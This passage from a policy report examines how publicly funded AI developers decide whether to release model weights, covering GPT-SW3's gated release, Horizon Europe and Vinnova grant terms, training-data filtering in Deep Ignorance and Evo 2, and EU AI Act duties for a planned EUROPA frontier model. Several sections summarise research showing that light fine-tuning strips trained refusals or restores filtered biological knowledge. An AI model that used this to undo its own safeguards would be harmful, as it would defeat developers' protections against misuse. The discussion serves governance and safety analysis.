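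The evidence on personal data is also limited. Gillblad had warned about sensitive information, but AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 Model Card* (2022) states that none of the released files contains personally identifiable information. This may be true in the narrow sense that nobody can read names in a file of numbers, but a model can still repeat a name and address that it has memorised. To find out whether it does, testers usually have to try to extract such passages, and months of office use cannot replace those tests.

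The models also changed while the gate was in place. The open release included versions that AI Sweden had trained further to follow instructions, partly on data that another company published in April 2023, so the first approved users could not have tested these versions in January. A developer that changes a model between stages has to repeat at least some of the checks.

The stakes were modest in this case. Anyone could already download BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and the largest GPT-SW3 model did about as well on English tests as GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-SW3 mainly added fluency in the Nordic languages. An informal check was probably enough for GPT-SW3, but it would not be enough for a model that might help someone grow a pathogen.

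### Who paid, and what they could demand

Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency, supported the work through three contracts. According to Vinnova's *Language models for Swedish authorities*, the first provided SEK 6.6 million between 2019 and 2022 for language models in the public sector generally. Vinnova's *GPT-SW3* describes another, which provided SEK 6.1 million from September 2022 to September 2024 to try out the model in practice. The size of the remaining contract is unclear. The two known grants total SEK 12.8 million, a little over €1 million.

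Public money clearly paid for a substantial part of GPT-SW3, but the exact share is harder to determine. The call behind the second of these grants covered at most 60% of a project's eligible costs, according to Jaensson and Weisner (2022), in *Informationsmöte Avancerad och Innovativ AI*. The trial project must therefore have cost at least SEK 10.2 million, of which the participants had to find at least SEK 4.1 million. But some participants were public bodies, including a regional government and a national agency, as a presentation by Sahlgren (2022) shows. The team trained the models on Berzelius, a supercomputer that a private foundation donated to Linköping University's computing centre and the Swedish Research Council helped to fund.

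Vinnova's standard terms did not require AI Sweden to publish the weights. In its general terms, Vinnova (2021) required project partners to put their results to use, for example by selling, licensing or publishing them. It kept this rule in the following year's terms, which are attached to Vinnova's *Beslut om bidrag* (2022), a grant decision for an unrelated project. Releasing the weights under a gated licence would satisfy the rule, because it is a form of licensing.

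Vinnova also has an open-access rule, but its *Anvisning för öppen tillgång till vetenskapliga publikationer* (2020) limits the rule to peer-reviewed articles and explicitly excludes data. The first contract is older than these documents, and Vinnova can add special conditions to a particular grant. However, AI Sweden mentioned no such condition when it explained its decisions, so both the wait and the open release were probably voluntary.

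The trial project's partners were to use GPT-SW3 through a website or programming interface for tasks such as summarising and sorting text, according to AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 validation project*. They reported legal obstacles and said the model performed worse than others. The project ended ten months after the open release, so AI Sweden could not have withheld the weights if the final months had revealed a serious danger.

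### Stages under the Horizon Europe contract

Horizon Europe requires teams to disseminate their results "as soon as feasible". This requirement rarely adds time pressure once a team has described its model in a paper, but it matters more if the team has promised to disseminate the weights themselves.

A requirement to release results as soon as feasible can be read as allowing time for safety tests, even though a file can be uploaded within minutes of the end of training. If being able to upload were enough to make release feasible, researchers would also have to publish measurements before checking them, which nobody expects. The rules of the previous programme, Horizon 2020, support this reading. The European Commission asked for dissemination "as soon as possible", but not before the recipients had decided whether to protect the result, for example with a patent. A safety test likewise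 has to come before disclosure if the team is to act on it.

The Commission wrote an exception for patents into the contract but none for safety tests, so the comparison with patents doesn't settle whether a team may delay release for testing. Still, a few months of testing under a written plan should be acceptable. A year's delay because nobody had time to run the tests would be harder to defend. If the call sets a date for open weights, the team has to finish its tests by then or ask for a change.

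It is less clear whether free but gated access counts as open access. The European Commission defines open access as online access "provided free of charge to the end-user". Taken literally, this covers a gated download, since an approved user gets the file online and pays nothing. But a gate makes little sense with the open licences the Commission requires for research data.

In its rules for online research facilities, the Commission describes "open and free access" as access "without selecting the users", which also counts against gated release. Its definition of open access omits these words, perhaps on purpose, so one could argue that gates are allowed. Even so, a team that has promised open access and then approves users by hand would probably lose that argument. The answer is less clear for an automatic form that admits anyone who gives a name.

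Most teams can tolerate this uncertainty because open access to models is only a recommendation. Gated access can also satisfy the duty to let others check a paper, as long as the people who want to check it can get access. AI Sweden's criteria would have been a problem because AI Sweden could refuse people without a Nordic affiliation, such as a French researcher who doubted a result.

The recipients own the results, so they set the criteria for access unless the call or a security review does. Unless joint owners agree otherwise, each must give the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation before licensing a joint result to an outsider. Admitting 50 research groups would mean granting 50 licences under these terms. Joint owners would do better to agree in writing on one set of criteria and let one partner apply it.

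The Commission's rules for research facilities are a useful pattern for gated release, though they don't apply to model weights. Expert panels select the researchers who may use a facility, and at least half of each panel must normally be independent of the project. For online facilities, a call may allow "objective eligibility criteria", such as belonging to a university. Independent members on an access panel would make it harder for a company to keep out competitors in the name of safety.

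### A model that is ready in month 30

Suppose a 36-month project finishes training its model at the end of month 30, and the team wants to publish the weights before the grant ends. The table shows a workable schedule.

| Time | Step | What the team has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end of month 30 | Plan the tests and access criteria | Which results would stop a release, and who decides |
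| Months 31 and 32 | Evaluation, including attempts to remove safeguards by fine-tuning | Whether anyone outside may have the weights |
| First half of month 33 | 15 days' notice to partners, with the test results | Whether a partner has a valid objection |
| Middle of month 33 | Gated release | Which applicants get the file |
| End of month 35 | Review of feedback and any new tests, then a second notice | Whether everyone may have the weights |
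| Middle of month 36 | Open release | Which licence and warnings to attach |
| End of month 36 | End of the project | Who looks after the model without funding |
| End of month 38 | Final report | How to explain what the team released or kept back |

The first notice may not be required, because dissemination means public disclosure, and giving the file to selected users isn't public. Sending it is still sensible, because a partner with a good objection should raise it before any copies leave the consortium. The team needs the second notice unless the first already covered the open release.

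This schedule leaves two and a half months to learn from approved users, and a single objection in month 36 could delay the open release until after the project ends. AI Sweden kept its gate for nearly four times as long. If this team did the same, the gate would last until month 43, more than six months after the grant ends. The Commission, like Vinnova, pays only for costs that arise during the project. To fit a gate of that length into the funded period, the team would have to finish training by about the end of month 23.

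A team that can't train earlier could ask a university computing centre to take over managing access to the weights. It could also publish a smaller version of the model in month 33 and use the remaining time to test the full one. However, tests on a small model may miss abilities that appear only in a larger one.

### A failed test after the money is gone

Suppose the team passes its first tests and begins the gated release, but a partner's objection delays the open release. In month 39, an approved user reports that after a little fine-tuning, the model gives real help in breaking into hospital networks.

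In month 32 the team would still have had four months of salaries to retrain the model, test it again or build a hosted version. By month 39 the researchers have moved to other projects and the computing time may have run out. The grant will not pay even for the time needed to repeat the user's test. The team can still stop approving users and cancel the open release without more funding, and it can rely on the grounds for withholding weights permanently, such as its legitimate interests.

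The team's duty to exploit the model continues after the funding ends, until month 84, but continued research in a partner's own laboratory should be enough to meet it. If the contract lists open weights as a deliverable for month 36, the team is already late and has no budget for an alternative. If the contract instead lists a decision on release, the team can meet that deliverable by deciding not to release the weights.

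The team can do much less about the copies it has already given to approved users. In its licence, AI Sweden reserved the right to change the terms on 30 days' notice, and users who rejected the new terms had to erase the model. A team could use a clause like this to recall dangerous weights, but it would have to trust users to delete them. AI Sweden also called its copyright licence "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and users who wanted to keep the model could cite those words. It reserved the right to restrict use remotely as well, but it is hard to see how this would work for a file on someone else's computer. A team should therefore run its most demanding tests before the gated release, rather than between the gated and open releases.

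Funders could prepare for late discoveries too. Vinnova can ask former project partners for information up to three times in the ten years after the final report is due. It could use this right to ask whether a gate is still needed, but it would have to change its cost rules before it could pay for new tests.

### Whether a delay is worth having

If the weights eventually become public, staged release delays criminals but doesn't stop them. Meanwhile, honest researchers without access lose time, and every approved copy is another chance for a leak.

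The delay can still reduce the harm, because defences may improve and stronger models may appear while the developer waits. Between the two Swedish releases, for example, Meta published Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. But the developer can't count on either change, and can benefit from them without a gate or any feedback.

The better reply is that a delay gives the developer time to run tests and, if they go badly, to stop. GPT-SW3 is a weak example. Ekgren and colleagues called the gate a compromise "between openness and caution", but they already intended to release the models completely, and their release plan did not specify any result that would prevent this. They also thought talk of apocalyptic risks was "greatly exaggerated" and worried more about a few companies controlling the technology. That position was defensible for a model of this kind, but it leaves unclear whether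 the pre-release was a real test or a waiting period.

A funder can easily ask the team, before training ends, which results would lead it to withhold the weights. If the team can't think of any, it might as well publish the weights at once so other researchers don't have to wait.

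## Releasing weights with dangerous capabilities left out

A team worried about a particular capability can also train its model without it and then publish the weights. The usual method is training-data filtering, which removes material on a hazardous subject before training begins. If filtering works, the model never gains the knowledge that trained refusals would only hide, so a malicious user has to teach it the subject.

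### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, a size that a university consortium could train. They trained several models from scratch on equal amounts of text, some with filtering and some without. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of all documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

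The researchers then tested the models on subjects related to biological weapons, chosen as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When they had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjusting the weights) and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Older safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within several hundred steps.

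This is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were first trained on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect collecting good training material to be the bigger obstacle, because it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. That is plausible for practical laboratory knowledge but less so for genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases.

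Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered well when the researchers showed them a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage. The researchers used weak models and multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how effective a filter would be in a model that can plan laboratory work.

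The study was partly a public project. Its authors worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The cloud company CoreWeave donated processors for developing the filters, and the researchers ran the attacks on Isambard, a computing cluster that a group of British universities maintains with the Met Office, the national weather service.

### A genome model without human viruses

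Evo 2 is a better-known model with a deliberate gap in its capabilities. It predicts the effects of mutations and writes new DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, an independent nonprofit in California, developed it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and researchers from Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. Training took several months on more than 2,000 processors on NVIDIA's cloud platform, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), and few research grants would pay for that much computing.

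Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions of the Evo 2 model, with 7 and 40 billion parameters, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained the larger version on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria.

The gap had the intended effect on the model as released. Its predictions about mutations in human viruses bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it produce proteins from such viruses, the results were essentially random. The developers then published everything, including the weights, code and training data. Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports over 100,000 downloads of the models from one hosting site alone.

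The omission left much of the model's value intact. Arc's researchers used Evo 2 to design viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The model is much less useful for developing vaccines against human viruses.

Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get around their precaution, and Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that it did, at least in part. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, they report that further training restored some of the missing ability quickly and with little compute for viruses closely related to those in the new training data, but much less readily for more distant ones. The model's predictions about mutations remained weak even after this training. The team also found signs that the filtered model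 had picked up some relevant knowledge indirectly.

The two groups of researchers measured different things, so their results don't show that filtering works better for language models than for genome models. Both sets of results support the view in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse an open model but does not block them.

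Even the delay from filtering may get shorter. Retraining a specialised model has required technical skill, but *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that general-purpose AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers removed. How well filtering works therefore depends partly on other companies' models, which may improve after the weights are public.

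### Hacking is harder to leave out

Moonshot, a commercial start-up in Beijing, tried a similar approach with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

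The filtered model is therefore far better at hacking than its unfiltered predecessor, and the filter removed only about a tenth of the new model's score. A likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming, and a company that wants to sell a good programming model can't remove the code from its training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot considers this its most capable open-weight model in its size class.

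This fits an explanation that O'Brien and colleagues offer for their results. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Much of a model's hacking skill comes from material that nobody would want to remove. In that respect it resembles a tendency, though it is neither a tendency nor a set of rare facts. A public funder should therefore be wary of a proposal that promises to filter hacking ability out of a strong programming model.

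### Why biology is the sharpest case

Filtering looks more promising in biology because developers can identify much of the dangerous material, such as the genomes of certain viruses. It is also more necessary there, because a tool that reads and writes genetic sequences has no plain-English requests to monitor or refuse, as a hosted chatbot does, and many such tools run on the user's own computer. They also need much less computing power than the largest language models, so a university group can build one on an ordinary grant.

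Universities do build most of them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey paid for by the grant-maker Sentinel Bio, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Universities produced the vast majority of those whose origin is known, though companies were more prominent among the best-known models. The academic habit of sharing is visible in the figures:

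| What developers did | Share of all models |
|---|---|
| Published code for running the model | 58% |
| Published the training data | 46% |
| Published the weights | 23% |
| Documented any safeguard | 3.2% |
| Documented a risk assessment before release | 2.5% |

The 3.2% figure overstates how common safeguards are outside large general-purpose language models, which make up more than half of the models with safeguards. Among the other models, only 1.4% have any safeguard, and about a third of those, roughly six models, filtered their training data. Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3% of an earlier sample of more than 360 models (*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*).

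Epoch AI used AI to extract most of the information from published papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the AI found, but the AI may have missed others, and developers may have taken precautions they never wrote down. More importantly, most of these models, such as those that predict whether a drug will dissolve, probably need no safeguard because they would be of little use to a terrorist.

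The Global Risk Index, by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives a better idea of how many models do need one. Its researchers found 1,131 biological AI tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced more closely. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of these "Red", the highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review. Slightly more than half needed no immediate action.

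Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that over 60% of the tools in the highest group were open source. That is at least eight tools, few enough for funders to look at each one. But people can already download these tools, so it is too late to filter them. The index is more useful for helping funders decide which kinds of proposals to ask about filtering.

### Whether the filtered model is the promised one

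Filtering avoids much of the conflict between a funding call's openness requirement and safety concerns, because the team still publishes weights. Whether the filtered model satisfies the grant depends on how the contract describes the deliverable. A Horizon Europe team that promised "the weights of the final model" meets that promise by releasing the filtered model, but a team that promised a model covering all known viruses would fall short with a version that leaves out human viruses.

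Leaving out dangerous capabilities would hardly matter for many projects. A model that knew nothing about advanced virology could still have met the terms of the EU's €25 million language-model call. But a project that aims to predict which flu strains will spread can't exclude knowledge of flu. The hazardous ability is close to the one the project is meant to build, so the team has to consider gated access, hosting or withholding instead.

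The other difficulty is that a developer has to choose a filter before training, whereas it can decide to withhold weights as late as the day before release. If the team discovers a dangerous ability in month 32 of a 36-month project, filtering would mean retraining the model from the start, and the team probably wouldn't have the computing time to do it. Safeguards added after training are quicker to apply but much easier to undo.

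Applicants should therefore describe the filter in the proposal, including what it will remove and which uses the model will lose. This helps them compete for funding, because they can offer the open weights that evaluators like and give a better answer to questions about misuse. They should still make the release depend on tests, because a filter can work as designed and leave most of the ability in place, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows.

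A team could also serve researchers who need the missing ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. A consortium could do this on its own servers while everyone else downloads the filtered weights. The consortium could instead train a second, unfiltered version and keep it private, but that version would also be a result of the project, so the public-emergency clause would cover it.

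### Disclosing the filter and the removed data

Scientists need to be able to check a claim that filtering made a model safer, but a full account of the filter may help someone undo the filtering. This conflict is limited, because outsiders can reproduce the released model from the data that remained. They need the removed data only to check the filter, for example to see whether it removed too much or to train an unfiltered model for comparison.

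Under a standard Horizon Europe grant, the duties differ for each item.

| Item | Duty | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Description of what the team removed, and how much | No separate duty, but a good article would include it | Publish |
| Filter code and keyword lists | Opening them is recommended; access for checking the article, if needed | Publish unless they reveal something hazardous |
| Remaining training data | Open, unless an exception applies | Publish where copyright and privacy allow |
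| Removed data | Arguably the same | Keep closed and give the reason in the data management plan |
| Test results | Open, unless an exception applies | Publish scores, but not hazardous test material |

The duty arguably covers the data the team removed, because sorting millions of documents is systematic processing, which can turn reused data into research data. The team could reply that it never used the documents it removed. It can avoid this argument by relying on its legitimate interests, and it has a strong case for doing so. The documents may all be public already, but the team has gathered the relevant ones in one place, so sharing them would spare an attacker much of the work that O'Brien and colleagues expect to slow an attack.

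The researchers published their filter code and models, including unfiltered ones, but kept the removed documents private as a precaution. Publishing the code and models was reasonable because the removed material was a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material, and the models were weaker than others already available. A team with truly hazardous material should decide whether to release the filter and whether to release the removed data as a single decision, since keeping the data private protects little if anyone can recreate it by running a public filter on a public dataset.

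Evo 2's developers published the training data and stated which group of viruses was missing. Their decision was easier because biologists already know which viruses infect animals and plants, so the disclosure revealed little.

O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mentioned filtering but gave no precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. A grant holder could not safely be as vague as these companies in a scientific article. If the article's main conclusion is that the filter works, the validation duty may extend to the filter, although access to the filter can be confidential. Epoch AI does something similar with its survey. It publishes the database without the details of safeguards and offers those details to people with a legitimate interest.

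### What funders ask for

The EU's questions about misuse already give applicants a reason to propose a filter, and an ethics panel could require one for a particular project. NIH's restriction on genomic models is stricter, but it is a privacy rule and does not address pathogens.

In August 2026, outside experts at RAND recommended nine broader controls against AI-enabled biological weapons, including protection for biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). These measures are not grant conditions. RAND is also developing a calculator that will use a model's characteristics and the developer's release plans to estimate the risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. A funder could ask biology applicants to attach the result, though RAND does not intend it as a safety certificate.

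A sensible condition would also let a team explain why it needs no filter. In *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model trained on viruses, the developers judged the risk low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans. Even a few dangerous viruses may be enough to create a risk, but a reviewer can check a specific reason like this and ask for tests if it seems weak.

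If a funder requires a filter, it should also require a test of how easily someone can undo it. Evo 2's developers tested the model as released, and it passed. Other researchers found the weakness months after the weights became public, when they trained the model further.

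## Publicly funded frontier models and the EU AI Act

Most publicly funded models have been well behind the best commercial ones, which limits how much harm their release could do. The EU launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026 to catch up. The winner is to build a model that rivals the world's best and publish its weights. But a model that capable would also fall under the EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models.

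### A contest for one very large model

The European Commission, EuroHPC JU and the AI-BOOST project jointly announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The Italian supercomputing centre Cineca set out the main terms in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). Entrants had to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters, more than 13 times the minimum in the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2023. A company had to lead the project, though universities could join. The companies had to be based in the EU and under EU control. Applicants also needed experience with models of over 100 billion parameters, which few European groups have.

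The single winner gets up to 2.5% of the EuroHPC JU's total computing capacity for a year. The announcements mention no cash. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission said it expected open models that public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe could use.

Cineca lists "open weights and architecture" among the requirements of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, along with full alignment with the AI Act. In its *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, the trade association DIGITAL SME writes that applicants commit to open science and "broad community access". This wording is looser than Cineca's, because a hosted model might provide broad access without open weights.

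None of these announcements names a licence, sets a release date, requires a safety test before release or makes an exception for a dangerous model. Cineca refers applicants to a separate guide, which may contain such terms. Winners of the earlier contest could publish their findings instead of the model, but the announcements don't offer that option. They also don't limit the weights to European users, whereas the Commission planned such a limit in its €25 million language-model call. On the published terms, the EU would therefore put fewer conditions on who receives its most ambitious model than on who receives a more modest one.

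### What the winner has promised

On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, which sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. The other members are two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Domyn has trained large models before, including one with 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

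Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised a release within a year, as Marchandon reported in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. He said the model would be trained from scratch, fully open-source and reproducible, and free for companies and governments to run on their own machines. By late October, the plan was to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). By then, Domyn had released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, which it trained on the Leonardo supercomputer.

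Reproducibility is a bigger commitment than open weights, because outsiders can't repeat the training without the data. Domyn also plans to collect data from governments and other institutions. If some of that data is confidential, Domyn will have to leave it out or give up on full reproducibility.

A company that pays for its own training can decide whether to release a model's weights after seeing what the model can do. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of one model, Muse Spark Open, and kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Domyn, by contrast, has promised to open its most powerful model before anyone knows what it can do.

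### What the AI Act requires of an open model

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission says a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, images or video.

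The developer of such a model has to write technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and give information to companies that build on the model. The developer also needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data. Developers from outside the EU have to appoint a representative there.

Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these obligations. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and may not charge for the model. The developer then doesn't have to provide documentation to the AI Office and other companies, or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because people can't tell from the weights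 what the model was trained on. Domyn is based in the EU and needs no representative, so the exemption would spare it the two sets of documentation. A non-commercial licence, which the earlier contest allowed, would probably not qualify.

The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which broadly means that it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm on a correspondingly large scale. The developer then owes all the ordinary duties whatever its licence, plus several more. It has to:

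- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption may cover a university group's model of the climate or of proteins. It is unlikely to cover EUROPA, because the Commission wants businesses and public authorities to use the model. Releasing EUROPA free of charge would not change this, since supplying a model for free in the course of commercial activity can still count as placing it on the market. The exemption is harder to apply when a university trains a language model for research and then publishes it under a licence allowing any use. The university could say that research was its only purpose, but allowing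 any use suggests that it had others.

The Commission has proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay and simplify the rules for high-risk uses such as AI in hiring. None of the changes it lists would alter the open-source exemption or the duties for systemic-risk models. In October 2026, Constantin still described the exemption as not covering systemic-risk models.

### On which side of the line EUROPA might fall

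The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate this number with a simple formula:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. The contest's organisers favour a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, so most parameters are idle at any moment.

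The table applies the formula to two existing models and two hypothetical ones. Soofi S comes from a consortium led by the German AI Association, and its figures are from Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi*. The calculation for Domyn Edge assumes that all parameters are active.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domyn Edge | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
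| Soofi S | About 3 billion of 30 billion | 27 trillion | 4.9 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Large mixture-of-experts model | 40 billion of 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 36% |
| Large dense model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 360% |

Both hypothetical models meet the contest's minimum size, but only the dense one exceeds the Act's compute threshold. Domyn has announced EUROPA's approximate size, but that is not enough to determine whether it will exceed the threshold. If trained on 15 trillion tokens, EUROPA would reach the threshold at about 111 billion active parameters. If trained on 27 trillion, as Soofi S was, it would do so at about 62 billion.

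The size of the award doesn't show whether training would reach 10^25 operations either. To do that many in a year, a computer has to average 3.2 × 10^17 per second. If one processor sustains 4 × 10^14, a reasonable assumption for a recent AI chip, that takes about 800 processors running day and night. An award of 2.5% provides this many only if the whole network has about 32,000 of them. EuroHPC JU (2026) had bought 12 supercomputers by February, including two of the largest class, so the award could plausibly fall above or below the threshold. Domyn (2026) is also building a supercomputer with NVIDIA and the United Arab Emirates, and any training it did there would count toward the total too.

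In applying the AI Act's computing threshold, the European Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model. It also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is public. Developers are expected to estimate the total before a large training run starts, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that the model will exceed the threshold.

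### Arguing about the classification

The Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria annexed to the Act include how autonomously the model works, which tools it can use and how many parameters it has. A mixture-of-experts model with 500 billion parameters would therefore attract the Commission's attention even if most of them were inactive for any given token.

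A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is weaker than the most advanced models. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees. Arguing that the model has good safeguards generally doesn't work, because the Commission holds that safeguards reduce a risk without changing the fact that the model presents it. It is less clear how this applies when the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, since no more dangerous version of that model ever existed.

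This argument would be awkward for EUROPA. The Commission asked for a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems, and in June it promised one "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". To avoid the extra duties, Domyn would have to persuade the Commission that its model fell short of the one it was chosen to build.

The argument might still be correct, because commercial models may be far ahead by the time EUROPA appears in 2027 and the threshold is becoming outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. Their statement is reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online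 copy of the code run by one of the experts.

### How the code of practice treats published weights

The code is voluntary. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to do so in some other way. Signatories write down how they will manage systemic risks, test the model, and report to the AI Office before placing it on the market. They also set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead.

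None of the code's commitments forbids publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model. The clearest provisions on published weights concern theft. Signatories have to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them, but they are exempt if anyone can already download a more capable model. EUROPA might qualify for this exemption, because Chinese companies already publish very strong models. The exemption makes sense for thieves who want the best model they can get, but less sense when a model is weaker overall and unusually good at one dangerous task.

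The commitment to reduce risks covers a model's whole life, including after release, but the developer can do little once the weights are public. Meeting the commitment therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to publish. Under the Commission's rules, a developer must report a serious incident if hackers steal the weights of a systemic-risk model, but it has no theft to report if it publishes them, even though the same hackers may then obtain them. This difference is justified only if the developer has first made sure that the model is safe to release to the public.

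### When open weights can't contain the risk

Suppose EUROPA's model crosses the threshold, and two months before release testers find that it gives inexperienced criminals real help in attacking a power grid. A little fine-tuning removes its trained refusals. Filters and customer checks would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but only if Domyn hosted the model itself.

The AI Act should prevail over the promise of open weights because it is legislation, and the organisers of a contest can't permit the winner to break it. They also made compliance with the Act one of their own requirements. Domyn is therefore in a better position than a Horizon Europe team whose call requires open weights, which might have to weigh two duties of equal rank in its grant agreement against each other.

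It is hard to show that publishing the weights would break the Act. The Act requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no numerical threshold above which a release is illegal. Under the code of practice, the developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and one that has publicly promised open weights has a reason to choose lenient criteria. But if a risk is unacceptable even by those criteria, and no safeguard would still work after publication, the developer can mitigate the risk only by keeping the weights private.

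A supporter of release could reply that the marginal risk is small, a claim that should be tested by comparing the model with those already public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying openness to demonstrated safety and the context of each release. The contest's published terms instead treat openness as a goal in itself.

According to Constantin, the Commission can demand evaluations before a release and fine a developer 3% of its global turnover. But here it would be judging a project that it chose, supplied with computing time and presented as proof that Europe can compete. Its officials may handle the case well, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if independent testers examined the model and published their conclusions.

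### Who would bear the cost

If Domyn kept the weights private, the public would bear much of the loss. Other researchers could have used that computing time, and Domyn can't give it back. Companies and public bodies that had planned to run the model themselves would have to look elsewhere. Domyn would lose some prestige, but it could sell access to the hosted model and might earn more than it would from an open one. A genuine safety decision could therefore look like a company keeping a product that the public had helped to pay for. The organisers could reduce this problem by requiring free or cheap hosted access for researchers and public bodies whenever a winner withholds the weights.

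Domyn could also try to remove the dangerous ability by retraining the model. The award lasts for a year, so if the tests come at the end, Domyn will have to pay for the extra computing or ask EuroHPC JU to provide it.

If Domyn published the weights anyway, the victims of an attack would suffer the most serious harm. The people who removed the safeguards would probably not take over Domyn's duties under the Act. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant, and its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the dense model in the table, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Removing the safeguards arguably changes the systemic risk significantly, however little compute it takes, but a criminal would be unlikely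 to report to the AI Office even if the Act required it.

The organisers still have time to agree with Domyn on which test results would lead to gated or hosted access instead of public weights. They could also reserve part of the computing time for safety tests and for retraining the model if the results are bad.

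## What publicly funded projects have released and withheld

Publicly funded teams usually publish the weights of their language models, often without being firmly required to. When they withhold something, they tend to cite copyright, costs, privacy or European control, and rarely mention misuse.

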